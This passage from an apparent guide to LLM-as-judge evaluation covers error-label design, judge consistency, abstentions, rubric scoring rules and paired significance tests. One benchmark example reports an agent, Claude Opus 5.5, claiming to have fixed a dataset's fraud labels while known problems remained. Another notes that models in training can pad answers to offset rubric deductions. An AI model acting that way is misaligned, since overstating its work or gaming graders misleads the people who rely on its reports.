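If a translation renders "Do not drink alcohol" as "Drink alcohol", an annotator could call the error an omission, because "not" is missing, or a mistranslation, because the meaning is reversed. Both labels are reasonable, so the instructions need a rule, such as always counting an error that reverses the meaning as a mistranslation. Without a rule, a difference between two systems' omission counts may reflect only the annotators' habits. In Freitag and colleagues' study, one annotator used the label "awkward" for many errors that others put in different categories, and another hardly used it.

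Overlap between error types can also change the total. A comma splice could count as a minor punctuation error, with a weight of 0.1, or as a minor grammar error, with a weight of 1.

Merging error types that annotators confuse is often sensible, but developers should keep two types separate if they would fix the errors differently. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran reduced MQM to its broadest types but kept omission separate from other accuracy errors.

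Almaghout and colleagues' list had an "other" label with room for a description. Two people who used it almost never marked the same text (F1 of 0.02 to 0.04), which is unsurprising because the label covers unrelated faults. The number of "other" labels therefore means little, but the descriptions are useful. If several of them describe the same fault, that fault should get its own label.

### Freezing the list before a comparison

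Revising the list of error types is useful while developers are learning how a system fails, but it can bias a comparison. Suppose they build the list from an old system's failures, and it has labels for wrong doses and missing instructions. A new system makes fewer of these errors but often gives the steps in the wrong order. Because the list has no label for that fault, the new system looks better than it is. If the developers change the labels after seeing the results, they can also unintentionally favour one system by splitting or merging types until the difference looks convincing. A long list makes this easier, because the systems will differ on some labels by chance.

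A fairer procedure is to build the list from failures of both systems, have at least two people try it on a small sample, and settle the rules for overlapping types. The evaluator then finalizes the labels, their definitions, the severity weights and the judge's prompt, and applies them to outputs not used to build the list. Chirkova and colleagues suggest comparing two models by counting each model's errors separately as the list grows. This gives both models the same labels, but the list is still changing during the comparison, so the method is better suited to finding differences than to confirming them.

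If a new kind of fault turns up after the list of error types is set, the annotator can record it under "other" and the evaluator can add a label for the next comparison. Any older outputs in that comparison need relabelling with the new list; otherwise the fault will seem to have first appeared when the label was added.

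## From individual verdicts to totals

After settling the labels and the judge's prompt, an evaluator has to reduce thousands of records to a few numbers. The rules for doing this can change which system comes out ahead, even if every verdict stays the same. The first rule covers how to handle records that software can't read.

### Records that software cannot read

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Krishna Ayyagari ran a pilot with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The judges replied in free text and were told to give a verdict of A, B or tie. Software found no verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies, but in almost none of Haiku's. Gemini's failed replies had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. Ayyagari thinks the model kept repeating itself, probably because it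 had been given the smallest possible allowance for reasoning. The 24% is therefore not a typical rate for Gemini or for judges in general.

For the main experiment, Ayyagari enforced a schema that specified the record's fields and their allowed values. The explanation still came before the verdict. With the schema, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid on every benchmark. It isn't clear why the schema worked so well, since a loop inside the explanation field would still hit the limit.

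Suppose a judge assesses 100 answers, software can read 76 of the verdicts, and 57 of those are passes. Dropping the unreadable verdicts gives a pass rate of 75%, but depending on the 24 missing verdicts, the rate for all 100 answers could be anywhere from 57% to 81%. Counting the missing verdicts as fails would penalize the system for the judge's mistake. The evaluator should instead run the judge again on those answers and report how many verdicts are still missing.

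Counting an unreadable output as a fail is fair when the system being tested produced it. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. An agent scored zero if it finished but its output was missing or unreadable, while the researchers repeated any run interrupted by a timeout or technical error. Six cheap configurations left no valid output file in 7.1% of their runs, compared with 0.3% for four of the strongest. Dropping those runs would have inflated the cheap configurations' scores.

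Repeating interrupted runs can also inflate a system's score. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 60 software engineering tasks and repeated any attempt that reached a five-hour limit, although a customer would probably count such an attempt as a failure. They also excluded attempts that never received a valid grade. One model's published pass rate of 14.1% doesn't match any whole number of passes out of the usual 180 attempts, so it must come from fewer attempts, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many.

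### Valid records with unstable verdicts

A valid record contains one of the permitted verdicts, but the judge may choose a different one when given the same input again. In the main experiment, Ayyagari gave four judges identical inputs ten times each, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If seven runs favour one answer and three favour the other, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, a flip rate of 47%. The table shows the average over all comparisons on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark.

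| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and for those, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Haiku's consistency may be partly artificial, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from reusing stored responses. The study also did not measure whether the consistent verdicts were right. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) treats correctness and consistency as separate requirements, and keeps only judges that meet both and can produce structured output.

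Setting the temperature to zero lowers the flip rate more for some judges than for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Much of this noise cancels out over hundreds of prompts. Ayyagari's principal judge, Gemini, produced the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs. But with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

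Even in Gemini's ranking of the ten models, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were statistically indistinguishable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts. A perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number of pairs unresolved, so running the judge more often would not separate them.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that assessed them. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and judges from at least two model families. Five runs are weak evidence about a single item, however, because a judge that gives the same verdict five times could still have a 40% chance of giving a different one.

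### Verdicts of "cannot assess"

Abstentions also need a rule. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers sometimes dropped such responses and sometimes merged them with another category, but almost never reported this as a deliberate choice. They illustrate the consequences with 100 invented items:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
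|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: pass | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Humans: fail | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Humans: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The same counts give three sets of results:

| Treatment of abstentions | Judge's pass rate | Agreement with humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 45 of 80, or 56% | 50 of 70, or 71% | 0.42 |
| Count them as fails | 45 of 100, or 45% | 70 of 100, or 70% | 0.39 |
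| Keep a third category | 45% pass, 35% fail, 20% cannot assess | 60 of 100, or 60% | 0.37 |

A score that excludes abstentions measures the system only on the outputs the judge assessed. The agreement figure covers even fewer items because it also requires a human verdict. Neither figure applies to the whole set unless abstentions are unrelated to quality. Excluding abstentions could raise the score of a system that writes vaguely if the judge abstains on its weakest answers.

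If abstentions count as fails, the pass rate is the share of all outputs that the judge could confirm as good. That suits a release check for medication advice, where nobody should send out a dose that the judge couldn't verify. But it hides the difference between a wrong dose and an unverifiable one. And when a criterion describes a fault, such as "invents a study", marking it unmet because the judge can't tell treats the answer as free of that fault.

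With a third category, we can also check whether the judge abstains when people do. Here the judge abstained on only 10 of the 20 items that people could not assess. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the reasons may differ, since judges typically abstain because the output gives too little evidence, and people because the criterion is ambiguous.

However evaluators treat abstentions, they should report the abstention rate with the result. A kappa of 0.7 means much less when 40% of the items are excluded than when 5% are.

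### Rules for combining criteria

Suppose two systems each answer 100 medication questions. System A gives the wrong dose in 20 answers and is otherwise perfect. System B always gives the right dose but omits the instruction about food in 50 answers. The evaluator weights the four criteria by importance.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose (weight 4) | 80% | 100% |
| Correct duration (weight 3) | 100% | 100% |
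| Instruction about food (weight 2) | 100% | 50% |
| Plain language (weight 1) | 100% | 100% |
| **Weighted average** | 92% | 90% |
| **Share of answers passing everything** | 80% | 50% |
| **Weighted average, with zero for a wrong dose** | 80% | 90% |

Which system ranks higher depends on how the verdicts are combined, as well as on the pass rate for each criterion. System A scores higher on the weighted average, and its lead grows when an answer must pass every criterion, but System B scores higher when a wrong dose fails the whole answer.

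The weighted score of one answer is

score = Σ *wᵣyᵣ* / Σ *wᵣ*

where *wᵣ* is the weight of criterion *r*, and *yᵣ* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An answer with the wrong dose still earns 60% here, because the other criteria make up for it. As with MQM penalties, the exact weights can decide the order. Raising the weight of the dose from 4 to 6 would put System B ahead, by 92% to 90%.

Benchmarks use different rules to combine verdicts into a total because they measure different things. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranks models by the average share of criteria met, which separates a model that completes most of a task from one that fails outright. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, on the grounds that an answer with two of three required facts isn't correct. Under that rule, the more criteria there are, the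 more likely the judge is to fail a correct answer by mistake.

A veto limits the strict treatment to serious faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one in training, multiplying the weighted score by 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the score stays the same unless the response breaks a format rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a model in training can offset an ordinary deduction by adding content that earns points elsewhere, but can't offset a veto by adding content within the same part of the rubric. The drawback is that one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion can reduce a good answer's score to 0, so the judge needs to be especially reliable on those criteria.

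Heiner and colleagues sort their 1,287 criteria into four severity classes and pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion in the two highest classes, which hold 374 of them. In one task, an agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it reported that it had fixed the labelling while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet described what it had fixed and what it could not fix. The judge never sees the severities, and software applies them afterwards, so the researchers can apply a different rule to the stored verdicts without rerunning the judge.

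In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, a judge scores each part of a task from 1 to 5, and the task passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The minimum of 3 for each part made little difference, since only five more of 1,463 runs would have passed without it. The 85% threshold mattered more. The table shows the share of tasks that two configurations passed at different thresholds. Each configuration combines a model with the agent software that runs it.

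| Required score | GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | GPT-6 Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| 85% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| 90% | 20.8% | 14.3% |

The Luna configuration ranked eighth of 19 by average score, and the Sol configuration ranked seventeenth. Sol ranked eighth and Luna tenth by pass rate at the 85% threshold. Sol produced excellent work more often than Luna but acceptable work less often. Sol passed only two more of the 77 tasks than Luna at 85%, which is weak evidence that it is better by that standard.

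The ranking of all 19 configurations was fairly stable across thresholds. The rankings at 75%, 80% and 90% each had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%, although the overall pass rate fell from 54% at the 75% threshold to 18% at the 90% threshold. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found a correlation of 0.965 between the rankings of 20 models at thresholds of 50% and 75%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that changing the weights or grouping the criteria did not consistently improve results. Improving the criteria is therefore likely to be more worthwhile than refining the weights. The choice of rule still matters when two systems are close or fail in different ways.

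### Averages over answers and criteria

An evaluator can pool all the verdicts or average the scores of separate answers. InFoBench pools them, so the system in the earlier example, which met three of three requirements and then four of eight, scored 7/11, or 64%. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, calculates a weighted score for each task and averages those scores equally. If all requirements had equal weight, that method would give the InFoBench system (100% + 50%)/2, or 75%.

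The choice has a larger effect on agreement with humans. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with two criteria. 80% of answers meet criterion A, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. Only 5% meet criterion B, where kappa is 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55. Pooling all the verdicts into one table gives a kappa of about 0.85 by their estimate, or 0.89 if the judge passes the same share of answers as the humans do on each criterion.

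Pooling inflates the judge's kappa because the combined table no longer shows which criterion each verdict belongs to. The judge gets credit for matching the general pattern that answers usually meet A and rarely meet B. A judge that passed every answer on A and failed every answer on B, without reading any of them, would have a pooled kappa of 0.75 but a kappa of zero on each criterion.

A third method combines each answer's verdicts into one result and measures agreement on those results. If an answer must meet both criteria, at most 5% of answers can pass, and agreement depends mostly on the hard criterion. If meeting either is enough, agreement depends mostly on the easy one. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the figures from all three methods when a rubric has more than a few criteria.

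Results for each criterion can reveal weaknesses that an overall figure hides. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas on the seven criteria, which included whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

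### Five correlation measures with one value

Rao and Callison-Burch show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. Researchers sometimes report several of these to show that a result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, but with pass-or-fail verdicts the extra correlations add no information.

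The lenient judge from the first section passed 40 of 50 good answers and 20 of 50 bad ones. Its phi coefficient is

φ = (40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

Phi is Pearson's correlation applied to ones and zeros, and the Matthews coefficient has the same formula. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. The 50 answers that humans failed share an average rank of 25.5, and the 50 they passed share 75.5. Ranking only relabels the zeros and ones, which doesn't affect Pearson's correlation, so Spearman's correlation also equals phi.

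Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of answers. The judge and the humans order a pair the same way when both pass one answer and both fail the other, which happens in 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs. They order 10 × 20 = 200 pairs in opposite ways, so the difference is again 1,000. The humans give the two answers different verdicts in 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs and the judge does so in 60 × 40 = 2,400, so the denominator is also the same.

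Cohen's kappa equals phi when the judge and the humans pass the same share of answers, and otherwise it is closer to zero. The difference can be tiny, though. This judge passes 60% of answers and the humans pass 50%, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408, so the pass rates show the judge's leniency far more clearly.

Phi, kappa and raw agreement do not distinguish false passes from false fails. All three would stay the same if the counts of 20 false passes and 10 false fails were swapped. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts, or at least sensitivity and specificity.

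The five measures differ again when the judge returns scores from 1 to 5 or uses a third category. Most of the reviewed papers that reported several correlations used graded scores, so needless repetition may be less common than the warning suggests.

### Rates for issue labels

Issue labels can support three rates. The share of outputs affected counts each output once, however many issues it has. Issues per output counts every issue. Issues per claim adjusts for length, because a longer output has more chances to go wrong.

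These rates can favour different systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that retrieve legal text and use it to answer questions. The table compares two of them on 149 questions about the EU's data protection law. BM25 and E5 are retrieval methods, and an issue is any unsupported or contradicted claim.

| | BM25 with GPT-4 | E5 with Mixtral |
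|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Claims with an issue | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Answers affected | 30.9% | 21.5% |
| Issues per answer | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The GPT-4 system made fewer errors per claim, but it wrote more than twice as many claims, so more of its answers contained an error. Based on these figures, a lawyer who relies on whole answers might prefer the Mixtral system, although its shorter answers may leave out more. Das and colleagues also report rates for contradicted claims alone. Several of these are higher than the rates for unsupported and contradicted claims together, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

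The percentages for claims come with standard deviations, which suggests that the researchers averaged the rates of individual answers. Pooling the counts would give about 3.1% and 4.3%. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) pools counts when it compares models, so a short report with one bad claim doesn't weigh as much as a long one. It also reports a measure as not applicable when its denominator is zero. Otherwise, an answer with no claims would appear to have an error rate of zero.

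An omission isn't a claim, so missing content needs to be measured against the number of required items. In the medication example, two of the four claims have an issue and one of the four required items is missing. Dividing all three faults by the number of claims would give 75%, and adding irrelevant but correct statements to the answer would lower that figure.

The number of issues per output also depends heavily on how readily the judge reports faults. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of summaries of mental health records, a judge reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than an annotator upheld. It still ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the annotator did, with a correlation of 0.77. *CliniCIRCA* recommends using the judge's counts to rank models but not as error rates, although the test ranked summaries, not models. In one summary, the judge reported 100 errors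 and the annotator upheld five. Such a summary can distort the average number of issues, but it adds only one to the number of outputs with issues.

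## Testing whether two systems differ

A gap between two systems' totals can come from the choice of prompts as well as from the quality of the systems. Suppose a judge gives one pass-or-fail verdict to each answer from systems A and B on the same 200 prompts:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A fails | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

System A passes 70% of the prompts and system B passes 62%. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise from the choice of prompts alone if the two systems were equally good.

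### McNemar's test

Only the 44 discordant pairs, the prompts that one system passes and the other fails, can show a difference between the systems. The 110 prompts that both pass and the 46 that both fail don't favour either one. If the systems were equally good, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would then be.

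The exact version adds up the probabilities of getting 14 or fewer heads in 44 tosses, and doubles the sum because a split of 14 to 30 would be equally surprising:

*p* = 2 × Σ C(44, *k*) / 2⁴⁴, for *k* from 0 to 14, = 0.023

The approximate version uses the normal curve:

*z* = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.41, which gives *p* = 0.016

Both *p*-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A *p*-value of 0.023 means that equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven 2.3% of the time. It is not the probability that the systems are equally good.

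The exact version is overcautious, though textbooks often recommend it for small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rate of several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With a threshold of 5%, the exact test's rate was below 3% in 88% of the scenarios, so it misses real differences more often than it needs to. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the mid-*p* test, a compromise whose rate never exceeded 5%. Its *p*-value is the exact *p*-value minus the probability of the observed split, here 0.0226 − 0.0065 = 0.016.

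All three versions lead to the same conclusion about A and B, but they can disagree near the significance threshold. In one medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, the exact test gave a *p*-value of 0.053 and the mid-*p* test gave 0.035. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

### What happens without the pairing

An evaluator who has only the two pass rates might treat them as results from separate sets of 200 prompts. The standard error of the gap would then be

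√(0.66 × 0.34 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.047

where 0.66 is the average pass rate. Dividing the gap of 0.08 by this gives *z* = 1.69 and *p* = 0.09, so the evaluator would report no significant difference. The calculation goes wrong because it includes variation in how hard the prompts are. A hard prompt tends to lower both systems' results, and most of that effect cancels when both answer the same prompts.

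The paired standard error uses only the discordant counts and the total:

√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)²/200) / 200 = 0.033

The paired 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gap runs from 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points, while the unpaired interval runs from −1.3 to 17.3. Even the paired interval is wide, and A's true advantage could be too small for users to notice. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not verdicts that would change if the judge ran again or mistakes that favour one system.

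### How many prompts a comparison needs

Let *d* be the share of prompts that are discordant and *δ* the true gap in pass rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

prompts. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* at 22% and *δ* at 8 points, as in the example, *N* is 262. Separate samples would require 547 prompts for each system. A four-point gap with the same *d* would require about 1,070 paired prompts, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If only 10% of prompts were discordant, 115 would be enough to detect the eight-point gap.

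*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this saving on real benchmark results. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the same questions on four benchmarks, giving 40 comparisons. Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factor in the 200-prompt example is 2.09. The benchmarks scored answers as right or wrong without an LLM judge, but the same formula applies to a judge's verdicts.

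Kotawala also found an easy mistake that halves the calculated sample size. Many calculators handle only independent groups, so a user may try to adjust their output for pairing by multiplying it by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' results. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028. The textbook formula and two popular programs gave 515 after this adjustment, because the figure they return for each group already leaves out the other group's variance.

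Kotawala's resolution ratio is the actual number of prompts divided by the required number. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, including all seven with gaps of two points or less, the ratio was below 1. In the worked example it is 200/262, or 0.76, although the result is significant. If A's true lead is eight points, a new evaluation with 200 prompts would reach significance only about 69% of the time. For a single comparison, the ratio is another way of expressing the *p*-value, so it is more useful for planning than as further evidence.

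Small evaluations can also exaggerate a gap or reverse it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tested ways of choosing which video frames a model sees before it answers a question. Of four improvements measured on 200 questions, three shrank on the full set of 900, by a factor of up to 3.8, and the fourth changed direction. When Lin drew random subsets of 200 from the full results, 35.8% reversed the sign of the overall difference. Lin calculated that 200 questions could reliably detect only gaps of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points. The formula above gives about nine points for the worked example.

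### Testing issue labels

The evaluator can apply the same test to an issue label by counting the prompts on which it appears in only one system's answer. Suppose the records for the 200 prompts give these counts:

| Label | Only in A's answer | Only in B's answer | Exact *p* | B's rate minus A's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 8 | 24 | 0.007 | 8.0 points (2.6 to 13.4) |
| Missing | 16 | 15 | 1.00 | −0.5 points (−6.0 to 5.0) |

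A passes more often overall. The labels also show that B includes unsupported content more often, while the two systems omit required content at similar rates in this sample. B's developers therefore have a reason to tackle unsupported content first.

The systems may still omit content at different rates, since the interval for "missing" includes gaps of up to five or six points in either direction. To show that the gaps for the two labels differ, the evaluator has to compare them directly, because a small *p*-value for one label and a large one for the other is not enough. Here the gaps differ by 8.5 points, and if they vary independently across prompts, the standard error is 3.9 points and *p* is about 0.03. This is weaker evidence of a difference than a reader might infer from the separate *p*-values of 0.007 and 1.00.

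The label counts also can't show that unsupported content caused B's extra failures. To check this, the evaluator should read B's answers to the 30 prompts that only A passed. If 20 of those answers contain an unsupported claim, the explanation is plausible. If only three do, most of A's lead must come from something else.

### Correcting for several labels

If two systems were identical, ten independent tests at the 5% level, one for each label, would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

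Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With two labels, the *p*-value of 0.007 for "unsupported" is below the first threshold of 0.025. It would still be below the first threshold with seven labels but not with eight, so the evaluator needs to decide which labels to test before seeing the counts.

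The more permissive Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%. With *m* comparisons, the evaluator finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then reports the differences with the *k* smallest *p*-values.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested 20 combinations of a judge and a bias-reduction method, measuring how much each raised agreement with human preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. One method, called "combined", had the judge reason step by step, score several criteria and assess each pair in both orders. Five of the 20 combinations had *p*-values below 0.05.

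| Judge and method | Gain in agreement | *p* | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 11.5 points | < 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 7.5 points | < 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 7.3 points | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both orders | 4.7 points | 0.004 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
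| Llama 3.3 70B, combined | 4.5 points | 0.011 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

The first three results remain significant under Holm's method, which Soumik used. The paper's results section mentions only two, but its abstract and *p*-values support three. All five would remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Holm's method suits a public claim that one system is better on a particular fault, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits developers who are choosing faults to investigate and can tolerate an occasional wasted search. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related, but Benjamini-Hochberg's requires them to be independent or positively related in certain ways. The tests may not meet that condition when a judge has to choose between labels, since a claim marked "contradicted" can't also be marked "unsupported".

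### Several verdicts from one prompt

Records often hold several verdicts for each prompt, and it is tempting to pool them. If each of 200 answers contains five claims, the evaluator has 1,000 verdicts but not 1,000 independent observations. A system that misreads one sentence of the source may get three claims wrong at once, and a hard prompt can cause failures on several criteria. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

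design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of verdicts for each prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five verdicts and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 1,000 verdicts then carry as much information as about 455 independent ones, and an analysis that ignores the correlation reports standard errors about a third too small. When the evaluator compares two systems, *ρ* is the correlation between the differences, because difficulty that affects both systems cancels.

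Claims raise a further problem for McNemar's test. Criteria match across systems, but A's third claim has no counterpart in B's answer. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts handles both problems:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take the complete records of both systems, with every claim, verdict and label.
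3. Recalculate the difference of interest, such as A's issues per claim minus B's.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling whole prompts keeps the verdicts from each prompt together, so the spread of the results reflects the correlation among those verdicts. Resampling individual claims would break up these groups and make the confidence interval too narrow.

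When prompts share a source, the evaluator should resample the sources, not just the prompts. For 200 medication questions written from ten leaflets, that means resampling the leaflets, and ten is a very small sample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with 100 mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for one model's score contained the true value.

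| Templates × problems from each | Problems treated as independent | Whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

When 40 coding tasks came from only two software repositories, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true value 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because every resample was the same. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for ordinary pass rates. Writing questions from more leaflets would be even better.

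Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group can greatly increase the number of questions needed to compare two systems when the groups are large. In Kotawala's analysis of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, two models differed by 6.6 points. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 if the 14 subjects were treated as groups, which is more than the 12,032 available. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but each subject had about 859 questions.

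That adjustment is right if the subjects stand for many others that the benchmark could have included. If the evaluator cares only about those 14 subjects in fixed proportions, the adjustment exaggerates the uncertainty. Qiu found a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Differences between subjects and difficulty levels looked like the effect of shared sources, but once the mix of subjects and levels was fixed, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 99% of the time.

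### Small samples

With few prompts, the usual confidence intervals can be badly wrong. If a system passes all 20 of its prompts, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since resampling 20 passes can only produce more passes. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Standard intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the normal curve for large samples. Even with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals for one system contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. For paired comparisons of two systems, the standard and bootstrap intervals both fell well short of 95% coverage at small sample sizes. They recommend a Bayesian model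 that starts from broad assumptions about the two pass rates and their correlation, then updates them with the results. Their main simulations gave this model an advantage by drawing pass rates from the same distributions it assumed. When those assumptions were wrong, it still generally did no worse than the standard intervals.

These findings are consistent with the good results for the approximate McNemar test. That test calculates its standard error as if the systems were equally good, so the error depends only on the number of discordant pairs. The standard interval's error estimate also depends on the observed gap and can shrink to zero when the results are extreme.

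Rare labels have a small-sample problem even in a large evaluation. If "wrong drug" appears in five of B's answers and none of A's, the exact test gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, the lowest possible with five discordant pairs. Six pairs in the same direction would give 0.031. A developer who finds five answers naming the wrong drug should fix the problem even though the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

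### The same tests for numeric scores

None of this requires categories. With a numeric score for each answer, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every prompt and tests whether the average difference is zero. The paired *t*-test divides that average by its standard error. Suppose the average difference on a five-point scale is 0.15 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. With 200 prompts,

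*t* = 0.15 / (0.9/√200) = 2.36

which gives *p* = 0.02 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.28 points. The same test also works on the pass-or-fail example if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. It gives *t* = 2.44 and a *p*-value of about 0.015, almost the same as McNemar's approximate test. The bootstrap needs no changes at all, and Kotawala recommends it for graded scores. If the scores are sound, they usually need fewer prompts than verdicts made by applying a cut-off to them.

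Rank tests reduce the influence of extreme scores. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the score differences on each prompt by size, then compares the ranks of those favouring A with those favouring B. It still treats a difference of two points as larger than a difference of one, wherever on the scale they occur. The sign test only counts which system scored higher on each prompt, so it doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores. On pass-or-fail verdicts, it is identical to the exact McNemar test.

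### Ratings that are not equally spaced

Averaging ratings from 1 to 5 treats each step as equally important, which may not be true. On the completeness scale from the medication example, moving from 1 (dose or frequency omitted) to 3 (both included) could matter far more to a patient than moving from 3 to 5 (nothing omitted). The last column of the next table gives these three levels values of 1, 4 and 5, which makes the first step three times as large as the second.

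| System | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Average, equal steps | Average, unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% | 3.2 | 4.1 |

System A has the higher average when the verdicts are given equally spaced values, but system B does when the spacing is unequal. Adding test items would make both averages more precise, but it wouldn't show which set of values is right.

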